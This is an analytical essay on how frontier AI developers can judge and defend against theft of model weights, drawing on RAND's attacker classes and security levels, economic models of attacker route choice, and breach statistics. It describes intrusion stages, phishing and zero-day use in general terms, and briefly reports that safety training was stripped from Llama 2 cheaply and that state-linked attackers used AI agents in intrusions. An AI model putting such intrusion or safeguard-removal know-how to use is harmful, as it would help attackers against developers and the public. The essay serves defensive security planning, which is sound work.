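# Cheap Routes, Weak Suppliers and Unseen State Capability: What Past Intrusions Tell AI Developers

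## State attackers, AI developers and the evidence from past intrusions

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The weights that make up a trained model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a rival company, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could use a copy almost immediately. A developer therefore has to decide how capable an attacker to prepare for, and much of what it knows about its attackers comes from the intrusions it has noticed.

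Suppose an AI developer's incident log shows phishing (messages that trick staff into giving up passwords or running harmful software) and a breach or two at suppliers, but no attacks through unknown software flaws, doctored hardware or employees secretly working for someone else. The log would look much the same under several explanations. Capable states may not be interested, or they may be trying and failing, in which case present defences will do for now. They may also have used phishing because it was enough, or got in by a method the company never detected.

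The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at a leading lab was not concerned about Chinese theft because the lab had seen no Chinese model that resembled its own work. This is hearsay, since the newspaper heard it from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studied AI risks for the US State Department. Even if the account is accurate, the official's reasoning is weak. As Harris's colleague Jeremie Harris pointed out, it holds only if a thief would enter the stolen model in a public ranking.

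Most of the incidents that have become public are ordinary. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about May 2026, lists several. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and in April an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model itself through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Gaining access to use a model is less serious than copying its weights, and the essay reports no theft of weights. Nothing in its account of the Anthropic lapses would have required a rare exploit.

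### How an intrusion unfolds

Stealing a well-guarded file usually takes an intruder several steps. The first is initial access, which means getting into some part of the target's systems, perhaps through a stolen password, a deceived employee or a flaw in a server that faces the internet. The first machine the intruder reaches often holds nothing useful, so the intruder moves from machine to machine (called lateral movement) and takes over accounts with more rights. The intruder has to stay hidden throughout, sometimes for months. The last step is exfiltration, which means copying the data out without setting off an alarm.

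The hacking group Lapsus$ went through these steps at the chip maker Nvidia in 2022. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says the group first got in purely by deceiving people, then found ways to move through the network. It stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, says none of this took advanced tools. States go through the same stages. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents for reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration.

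A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that makes use of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. No patch exists, so even a fully updated machine is open to attack. Many exploits use flaws the maker already knows about. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites the breach of the password-manager company LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years. At the other extreme, Ladish describes an exploit from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking software to governments, which took over an iPhone through a message that the owner did not have to open.

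An implant is hidden software or hardware that keeps an intruder's access open, so changing a password or patching the original flaw may not end the intrusion. RAND cites a 2013 newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants.

An investigator can therefore infer little about the later steps of an intrusion from a simple first step. An operation can begin with a phishing email and then use a zero-day three machines further in, where fewer people are looking.

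### Why the theft of model weights cannot be undone

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them through training is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the finished model is much cheaper. RAND estimated that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word each.

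A thief who copies a model's weights avoids paying for the training, data collection and research that produced them. The thief still needs computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might infer from them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, argues that stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen research idea is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to build on it.

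As long as a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It has no such control over a stolen copy. The copy would retain its safety training, which is part of the weights, but that training is easy to remove. Ladish's research group removed it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

After most breaches, a company can repair some of the damage by issuing new passwords or patching the flaw. It can't recall a copied file, which the thief can copy again and pass on. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Because copying leaves the original in place, a developer that misses the transfer may not discover the theft later, which is another reason to be careful about treating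 a clean log as evidence that nothing was stolen.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND thinks this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Size is less of a protection if copies are kept in many places. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected that practice to fade.

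### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The RAND report's terms are now commonly used to discuss this subject. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found a real-world use or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely. It also included a small number of state methods because several experts vouched for uses that are not public.

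The vectors fall into nine categories. Four vectors involve running unauthorised code, from attacks on unpatched software to a standing supply of zero-days. Four compromise existing credentials, four undermine the access control system itself, and three bypass it, for instance by finding a second, less secure copy of the data. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve hard-to-get access to data or networks, for example through wiretaps or leaked electromagnetic signals. Seven involve physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover. Three are supply chain attacks, and five involve human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and job candidates placed by the attacker.

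To judge who could use which vector, RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged:

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
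| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
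| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people from several professions, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND reserves the OC5 class for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Such an operation may spend a billion dollars on one target, on top of infrastructure that already exists. Its thousand people have expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" in fields that include cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations. They also have the resources of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure.

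The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs; at SL2, most professional opportunistic efforts; at SL3, cybercrime syndicates or insiders; and at SL4, most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND claims less for SL5, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. RAND lists protective measures for each level, and the requirements rise steeply, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than about the lower ones.

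RAND acknowledges how much its scale simplifies. Attackers differ in funding, skill, numbers, infrastructure and initial access, but the scale ranks them in a single order and defines each class as having every capability of the classes below it. The simplification is most obvious at OC3, which includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal syndicates. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

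On this scale, an OC5 operation can do everything an amateur can, including send a phishing email, so a phishing email in an incident log could come from an operation of any class. The classes also describe operations rather than the attackers who run them, even though the word "state" appears beside the top two. RAND says the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it classes the lower-priority work of capable hacker groups as OC2. One intelligence service could therefore run operations of several classes in the same week. Ladish makes this point by suggesting that SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets.

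RAND's feasibility scores come closer to describing attackers' behaviour. For each vector and attacker class, experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so more or less only states can use them. The scores account for the attacker's willingness to act, given the costs and risks, but only "when necessary to steal model weights". How often a vector is necessary depends on which easier routes the target has left open. A high score for OC5 therefore means that such an attacker could and would use the vector if it had to, but doesn't predict that the vector will appear in a company's logs.

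### Where developers stand on the scale

Outside estimates of the developers' current security levels are guesses. In February 2024, Ladish's "informed guess" was that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. The most recent public estimate is in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which in about May 2026 called the security of frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but does not show how it reached this conclusion. It also notes that Anthropic had adopted some SL4-type measures, such as letting only approved programs run.

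Security assessments differ more when companies are considered individually. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible, though DeepMind gave no justification. It says xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated non-state thief is "very implausible".

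Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the estimates rose by perhaps half a level. That may be progress, or it may only reflect different people making rough estimates. Even a company that has reached SL3 has, by definition, no assurance against OC4 and OC5. A single number can also overstate a company's security. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that one poorly secured copy of the weights can undermine an otherwise comprehensive system.

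Better estimates are hard to get, partly because developers have good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic redacted parts of its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in some cases to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Companies also grade themselves on their own scales. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on how it had implemented its "AI Safety Level 3" security standard, which is not one of RAND's levels. Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' security claims are accurate.

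There is less doubt about SL5, the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably take help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach it. A first set of detailed requirements, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed only in 2026.

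## How an attacker chooses the cheapest route

An attacker who wants a file can usually reach it in several ways, and the attacker pays for each of them in more than money. A route may use up months of staff time, reveal a tool that the attacker wanted to keep, or lead investigators back to whoever sent it. The full cost of a route adds these together:

full cost = money and time + exposure cost + expected penalty

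Exposure cost is the chance that using a tool reveals it, multiplied by the tool's value in later operations. The expected penalty is the chance that the victim or its government identifies the attacker, multiplied by the resulting harm to the attacker, such as from sanctions or retaliation. The cheapest route has the lowest total.

Suppose an intelligence service wants files from a technology company. It can phone the help desk and pose as an employee, break into a supplier whose software the company installs, or use a zero-day exploit that it already owns. Attackers don't publish their costs, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

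| Route | Money and time | Exposure cost | Expected penalty | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | $60,000 | 30% of $50,000 = $15,000 | 30% of $500,000 = $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Supplier | $250,000 | 10% of $1 million = $100,000 | 10% of $500,000 = $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Zero-day in stock | $50,000 | 20% of $5 million = $1 million | 10% of $500,000 = $50,000 | $1.1 million |

The exploit requires the least new spending because the service has already paid for it. But using it carries a one-in-five chance of losing a $5 million tool, an expected loss of $1 million. That makes it by far the most expensive route, so the service chooses the phone call instead.

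Other figures would give other answers. If identification cost the service $5 million instead of $500,000, the phone call would become the dearest route at $1,575,000 and the supplier the cheapest at $850,000. Failed attempts matter too. If only one call in three works, each success by phone costs $675,000 on average, more than a supplier route that always works. In the original table, the exploit becomes the cheapest choice only if its value in later operations falls below $625,000, perhaps because the software's maker is about to find the flaw. (When to use a saved exploit is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

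A criminal's calculation is simpler. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. This formula leaves out the risk of exposure, and an exploit's value rises with the number of victims. The paper makes an exception for attackers with particular high-profit targets in mind, and a state that wants one company's files fits that exception.

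Rob Joyce described a similar preference in January 2016, when he ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). He told a security conference that large networks offer many routes that are "easier, less risky, and quite often more productive" than zero-days, according to Good Morning America. GovTech reported that he named spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) as one of the likelier routes. Joyce had reasons to play down his agency's rarer tools, and Fortune (2016) noted that he left out its technique for slipping forged code into internet traffic. Still, his remarks are about preference, and an agency can prefer phishing while keeping a large stock of rarer tools.

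Some evidence also comes from outside the spy agencies. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) found that professional hackers continually weigh effort against the chance of success, and often drop a strategy that takes a lot of effort even when it might be very effective. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reviewed data on attacks and found that attackers exploit only a fraction of the tens of thousands of known flaws. Exploit kits, the ready-made packages sold on black markets, had settled at three or four exploits each, and attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. Those data mostly cover mass attacks, so they are weaker evidence about states.

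### The iterated weakest link

A defender would like to block the cheap routes first, but it can't see the attacker's costs. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, modelled this problem as a game in repeated rounds:

1. The defender ranks the threats by what it expects each to cost the attacker. It knows the price of its own defences, but its estimates of the attacker's costs may be wrong.
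2. The defender chooses which threats to block, if any.
3. The attacker, who knows the true costs, takes the cheapest threat still open, provided the attack pays.
4. The defender bears the loss, learns which link was weakest and can block it in the next round.

In the worked example, the defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5%, or $50,000, per round. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender faces 25 threats, the cheapest of which costs the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000.

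If the defender knows all these costs, its best choice is to block the 11 cheapest threats. The cheapest remaining threat then costs the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake, so no attack takes place. Ten of the blocked threats cost less than $25,000, and the eleventh costs exactly that. Böhme and Moore write that the attacker attacks only when doing so is profitable, but if that meant a strict profit, blocking ten threats would be enough. An optimum of 11 means that the attacker must also attack when it would only break even.

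The defender is safe even with 14 threats left open, because its attacker would gain no more than $25,000. Böhme and Moore put the return on its security spending at 51.5%, which implies that it spends about $16,500 per round on 11 defences to prevent a loss of $25,000.

Uncertainty changes the defender's best strategy. Böhme and Moore use σ for the spread of errors in the defender's estimates, and a σ of 1 appears to correspond to one $1,000 step between threats. They compare a defender that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each attack.

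| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences, single choice | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought in advance, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender that can choose its defences only once buys an extra one to be safe if it is slightly uncertain, but buys none if it is very uncertain, because it has little idea where to spend the money. It can afford to go without because the asset earns $50,000 per round and the attacker takes only half of that.

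A defender that can add defences after an attack buys fewer in advance and learns from attacks which others it needs. Suppose it has blocked the nine threats it expects to be cheapest for the attacker. Another threat, which it estimated would cost $26,000, really costs $23,500, so the attacker uses it. The defender loses $25,000 and blocks that threat, and it may be surprised again before the attacks stop. At a σ of 1, this defender is attacked in more rounds than one that can choose its defences only once. Its return on security spending is still higher, at 52.8% against 31.2%, because it pays for fewer defences it doesn't need. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are side effects of a sensible strategy. They count only the defender's own losses, and note that governments may still need to act where a breach harms others.

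The attacker in the model can carry out any of the 25 attacks at any time, but the defender's incident log contains only those that were the cheapest still open when the attacker used them.

### Payment cards in Britain

Böhme and Moore took their main real-world example from payment cards. British banks replaced signatures with chip and PIN, which uses a chip in the card and a secret number entered by the customer. Fraud in shops declined, as the banks had expected, but they had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would switch methods. Criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the cash from foreign machines that did not check the chip. Card-not-present fraud, in which a thief uses stolen card details online or by phone, rose far above the banks' forecasts. Many banks then gave customers devices to check PINs for online payments.

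Card-not-present fraud still accounts for most of Britain's card fraud losses. *FICO's UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* puts it at £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost in 2025, or about 71%. Computer Weekly reports the same figure for remote purchases, up 3% on the year. Banks have added one-time passcodes for risky online payments, but Which? says these deterred fraudsters only briefly. Criminals now trick customers into reading out the codes. Payment Expert (2026), covering the annual report of the banking trade body UK Finance, describes a general move from technical attacks to deceiving people.

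Closing a route still helped. Total card fraud in 2025 was below its 2019 peak of £620.6 million, according to FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, and it came to less than 5p for every £100 spent. The banks could also keep operating each time fraudsters changed routes, because they lost money in many small amounts and could see from customers' complaints and their own accounts where it was going.

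### When one theft is enough

AI developers can't count on either advantage. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) lists four conditions under which waiting for attacks is rational in its model: the defender can invest after an attack, it is uncertain which threats the attacker finds easiest, upgrading defences costs relatively little, and successful attacks are not catastrophic.

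The theft of model weights fits that last condition poorly. In Böhme and Moore's example, it would take 40 successful attacks to cost the defender as much as its asset is worth. If a single success were instead worth $1 million to the attacker, all 25 threats would be profitable, since even the most expensive costs only $39,000. A defender who had blocked 24 of them would still lose the weights through the one that remained, and would learn of that weakness only after the theft, if at all.

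The assumption still has some use here, though. Developers train new models, so they can learn from a theft how to protect the next one. Many intrusions also stop short of the weights, as the 2023 break-in to OpenAI's messaging system reportedly did, and a developer that catches such an intruder learns about a weak link without losing the weights. It can also pay testers to break in, a use of the model that Heitzenrater and colleagues mention. Developers can learn from other companies' losses too. *Monte Carlo Methods to Investigate How Aggregated Cyber Insurance Claims Data Impacts Security Investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) extended the model to insurers that pool their customers' claims. Pooled claims would help most against routes that criminals use on many companies, and much less against a route that a state saves for a few targets or one that no victim has noticed.

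A better fit for a theft that need succeed only once is the model in Ebel and Mitra (2022), *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. The attacker can make any number of independent attempts and wins if at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, then *y* attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*

The attacker multiplies this by *G*, the value of the prize, subtracts *c* for every attempt, and chooses the number of attempts that leaves the largest expected profit. When *s* falls below roughly *c*/*G*, even the first attempt has an expected loss, so a rational attacker makes none. Ebel and Mitra call the defensive effort needed to reach that point the Price of Deterrence.

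Suppose an attempt costs $1 million. To make an attack unprofitable, the defender must keep the success rate of each attempt below about 1% if the prize is worth $100 million, or 0.1% if it is worth $1 billion. The defender can also make attempts more expensive. If better detection raises the full cost of an attempt to $10 million, because attackers lose tools that are exposed and are more likely to be penalized, the threshold for the $1 billion prize rises to 1%.

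Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of defence spending is generally much higher than in an older model by Gordon and Loeb, which leaves out the attacker's choices and caps spending at about 37% of the expected loss. They assume that the defender knows how the attacker decides, which is optimistic when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. They also treat attempts as independent, but a help desk that has just caught one impostor is probably harder to fool the next day.

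### Partners with less to lose

So far we have assumed that one defender owns all the links, but the security of a developer's weights may also depend on a supplier or a hosting company, each of which sets its own level of care. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analysed how much effort people put into the safety of a shared system. He used city walls to illustrate three cases, in which safety can depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

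When a system is only as reliable as its least careful party, nobody gains by making more effort than that party. In Varian's model, each party gets a benefit *v* if the system holds and bears a cost *c* for each unit of effort. Each party will match the others' effort only up to the level that suits its own *v* and *c*. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the reliability of the whole system.

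An illustrative example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose effort *x* gives a probability of safety of 1 − e^−*x*, and each unit of effort costs each party 1. A developer with 1,000 at stake would choose 99.9% safety, while its supplier, with 10 at stake, would stop at 90%. The system would then be 90% safe, and any effort the developer made beyond the supplier's level would be wasted. If the two maximised their joint benefit, both would aim for about 99.8%.

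Adding partners tends to make this worse. Varian finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows if the parties' costs differ, because each new party may be the one with the highest cost of taking care. If all the parties are identical, their number doesn't affect reliability.

Varian's remedy is a negligence rule. A court, or presumably a contract, sets a standard of care, and a party that falls below it pays the other's losses if the system fails. Making the supplier pay for every failure doesn't work in general, because a developer sure of compensation has less reason to do its own share. The rule is limited in practice because a small contractor could never pay for a stolen frontier model.

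Varian also adds an attacker. If the defender's ratio of effort cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

Developers with similar models may instead face what *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* calls a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker attacks the least protected player and the others escape. A thief who would accept any frontier model does not need to break into the best-guarded company.

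### A minimum standard in simulation

One response to weak links is to require everybody to spend a minimum amount on security. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) tested this with a simulation in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*. It set 50 ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a victim's data and demand payment, against 5,000 companies. In each round, a company could invest in security, buy insurance or do nothing, and each gang considered 100 companies picked at random. A gang attacked when the expected ransom exceeded the expected cost and it could afford to try. The starting values came from published data, including an average 28% chance that a company would stop an attack.

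When security investment was voluntary, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs, even though each chose what looked best for itself. Most did nothing in the early rounds, and their protection decayed. They also lost everything when each had to invest at least 1% of its resources per round, about what real companies spend, although most of the money now went to security rather than to the gangs. A 2% minimum stopped the attacks within a few dozen rounds and left the companies with a sizeable part of their wealth. They spent less on security overall than under the 1% rule because the game ended much sooner.

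The difference came from timing. Under both rules the average chance of stopping an attack eventually passed 70%, but this took about 600 rounds at 1% and about ten at 2%. In the slower case, the gangs survived by robbing small, poorly protected companies until the well-protected ones had spent all their own money on security. A weakest-link rule emerged because robbing weak companies kept the gangs in business. Hastings and Sethumadhavan had not built one into the simulation.

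They don't claim the results are realistic in detail. Wealth in the main runs never grows, and when they added growth of 1% or more per round, the companies outgrew their losses with almost no security. A breach at one company also can't give an attacker access to another, so the simulation leaves out the supplier problem that Varian's model captures.

The result applies only partly to states. A 2% minimum worked by depriving the gangs of money before they could grow, whereas taxpayers fund an intelligence service whether or not it robs anyone. A minimum standard would not bankrupt such an attacker, but it could still make a developer's weakest supplier more careful.

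## Which routes intruders are seen to take

Two annual reports provide much of the public evidence on how intruders get in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police and insurers, for the year to the end of October 2025. Exploiting software flaws is the most common route in both, at 32% in Mandiant's report and 31% in Verizon's, well ahead of phishing. The two figures measure somewhat different things, so they support each other less than they appear to.

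### What each report counts

Mandiant calculates its shares only from the investigations in which it could identify how the intruder got in. A blog post by one of its executives, Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, omits this condition and gives the 32% as a share of all intrusions. The omission matters because the unexplained cases probably differ from the explained ones, for reasons given below.

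Verizon starts from more than 22,000 breaches, which it defines as incidents in which an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. Its ranking of entry routes leaves out employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse of their access, so a researcher who stole a company's files would not affect the 31%. Mandiant does include malicious insiders, who account for 6% of its cases.

Verizon also collected more data in bulk this year from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Some of the rise in exploitation, from 20% to 31% of Verizon's breaches in a year, may come from this wider collection. If a gang uses one flaw to rob 200 companies, it has chosen a route once but adds 200 breaches to the count, so counting victims favours routes that work on many targets at once.

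Mandiant's figures also vary a great deal with the kind of case:

| Way in | All cases | Cloud cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 6% | 27% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% | – |
| Prior compromise | 10% | – | 30% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Web compromise | 8% | – | 10% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% | – |
| Insider | 6% | 14% | – |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | 17% | – |
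| Brute force (guessing passwords) | – | – | 20% |

A dash means Mandiant gives no separate figure. Prior compromise means one group broke in and another then used that access, often after buying it. Web compromise covers malicious advertisements, rigged search results and infected websites.

### Old flaws and new ones

Mandiant uses "exploit" for any software flaw with a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of known flaws. The category therefore covers known, patchable flaws as well as zero-days.

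Intruders can use the same flaw both before and after a patch is issued. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and it classes all three as zero-days. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the company issued a patch in April 2025, and six more groups used it afterwards. Installing the patch promptly could have stopped those six but not the first four. At least two groups used Microsoft's SharePoint flaw before the July patches, and three more used it afterwards.

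Many victims are slow to patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. The median organisation also had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11.

Attackers keep using old flaws as well. Of the 991 catalogued flaws with detectable attack activity over 12 months, attackers targeted nearly half almost every day. About 80% of those had entered the public register before 2024. These figures cover attempts across the internet, many of which presumably failed, but they suggest that old exploits still work often enough to be worth using.

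Kutscher gives a figure that seems to point the other way. The mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated minus seven days, meaning that the first attacks came, on average, a week before the patch. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull the average below zero even if attackers waited for the patch in most cases. The figure also measures only when exploitation began, and most of a flaw's victims may come later.

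So neither 31% nor 32% can be read as the share of intruders who needed a zero-day. Both figures are also somewhat old. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws, so they can't show how that surge has affected the mix of routes.

### Are people the main way in?

Verizon's 2026 report found a "human element" in 62% of breaches. This figure counts people's unintentional contributions at any stage of a breach, not only at the start, so it doesn't by itself support the idea, common in security training, that people are the main way in.

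The evidence on initial access is weaker. Phishing began 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to persuade the victim, often by phone. Together they account for 22%, compared with 31% for exploitation. Mandiant's two kinds of phishing total 17%, about half the share of exploits.

Whether intruders get in more often through people or through exploits depends partly on what we count as "people". Credential abuse, the use of stolen or guessed login details, began another 13% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Including it brings the total for people to 35%, slightly above exploitation. Adding stolen credentials and insiders to Mandiant's phishing cases gives 32%, the same as exploits. But a stolen password does not always mean a deceived employee, since malware may have copied it from a computer or a company may have left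 it in published code.

Credential abuse was the most common entry route in Verizon's data a year earlier, at 22% of breaches. It has since fallen to 13%, partly because Verizon added pretexting to its list of entry routes this year and now files some breaches there that it would previously have counted as credential abuse. On the old list, the figure would have been 16%. Counting abuse at any stage of an attack, not just entry, credentials were involved in 39% of breaches.

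In the cloud, where organisations rent computers and software from a provider, the old saying holds up much better. Voice and email phishing account for 38% of Mandiant's cloud cases and exploits for only 6%. This is what the cheapest-route argument would lead us to expect. The provider usually maintains and patches the underlying machines, and the customer's staff can log in from anywhere, so a working login may be all an intruder needs. (How callers persuade a help desk to give them one comes later.)

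An AI developer probably has both kinds of system. Its researchers use cloud accounts and online services, and its network may also depend on internet-facing gateways and servers. If it based its priorities on only the overall column or only the cloud column, it would neglect one kind of system.

Both reports count successful intrusions, and the mix of routes that attackers attempt can be quite different. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the entry techniques they sought the models' help with, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation. Yet phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may improve less skilled groups' English without making their messages succeed more often against organisations.

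### What "third-party involvement" means

Third parties were involved in 48% of Verizon's breaches, up from 30% the year before. It is tempting to conclude that attackers got into nearly half of all victims by first breaking into a supplier. Verizon's definition is much wider than that and includes three situations:

- The intruder attacks the victim directly, but through a flaw in a vendor's product or a back door that someone has placed in it.
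- A vendor stores the victim's data, and the intruder steals the data from the vendor's systems, sometimes by logging in to the victim's own account there.
- The intruder first breaks into a vendor that has a connection or login to the victim's network, and then moves across.

Most companies run software that someone else wrote, so most breaches through a software flaw fall under the first heading. The vendor may never have been hacked, and may even have issued a patch that the victim didn't install.

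Mandiant uses a narrower definition, counting a case as a third-party compromise only if the attacker gains unauthorised access to one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and uses it to reach others. By that definition, the share is 5% overall and 17% in the cloud. Adding Mandiant's exploits to its third-party cases, as Verizon's rule largely would, would raise the 5% to about 37%. Most of the gap between the two reports therefore seems to come from their different definitions.

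The definition does not appear to have changed, so it does not explain the rise from 30% to 48%. Verizon introduces the three situations as a reminder, mentions no new rule and compares the two years' figures directly. However, attackers exploited such flaws at some stage in 32% of breaches, up from 18%. Most of those cases count as third-party involvement, so they could account for a large part of the increase.

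The 48% shows how often a victim's safety depended on something another company made, stored or connected, but for an AI developer it is a poor estimate of the chance that an intruder will come through a contractor.

### Spies and criminals

The overall shares for each route mainly reflect criminal intrusions. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of those where the type of outside attacker was identified. In Mandiant's cases, 41% of the attacking groups were after money and 16% were spying, up from 8% in 2024. Mandiant could not establish a motive for another 37%.

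Spies seem to rely on exploits more than criminals do. Verizon's 2025 edition found that about 70% of espionage breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw, compared with 20% of breaches overall. The industry figures in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) fit this pattern loosely:

| Victims | Breaches with an espionage motive | Breaches that began with exploitation |
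|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 22% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% |
| Education | 21% | 34% |
| Public administration | 33% | 40% |

Exploitation of flaws is more common in the industries that attract more spies. This is weak evidence about how spies get in, because criminals exploit flaws too, and most attackers in every industry in the table wanted money. Retailers had more exploitation than government bodies but far fewer spies. The table doesn't show what the spies themselves did in any of these industries.

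The 70% sits awkwardly with Rob Joyce's remark that large networks offer easier routes than zero-days. The two are compatible if many of the exploits were for flaws that already had a patch, since an exploit for a known flaw costs a spy agency little to use and not much to lose. Detection may matter as well. When a company discovers that attackers have used a flaw in its product, investigators can search every customer's systems for traces of it. A single well-aimed phone call leaves no such trail from one victim to the next. (How many zero-days attackers use in a year is a separate count, which a later section gives.)

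The machines that spies target also help explain why exploits suit them. Kutscher describes espionage groups that go after routers and the gateways through which staff connect from home. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. An intruder on one of them can read passwords as they pass through, without touching an employee's computer. Once the risk of exposure is counted, an exploit on an unmonitored device may be a better choice than a phishing email, which a suspicious employee could report.

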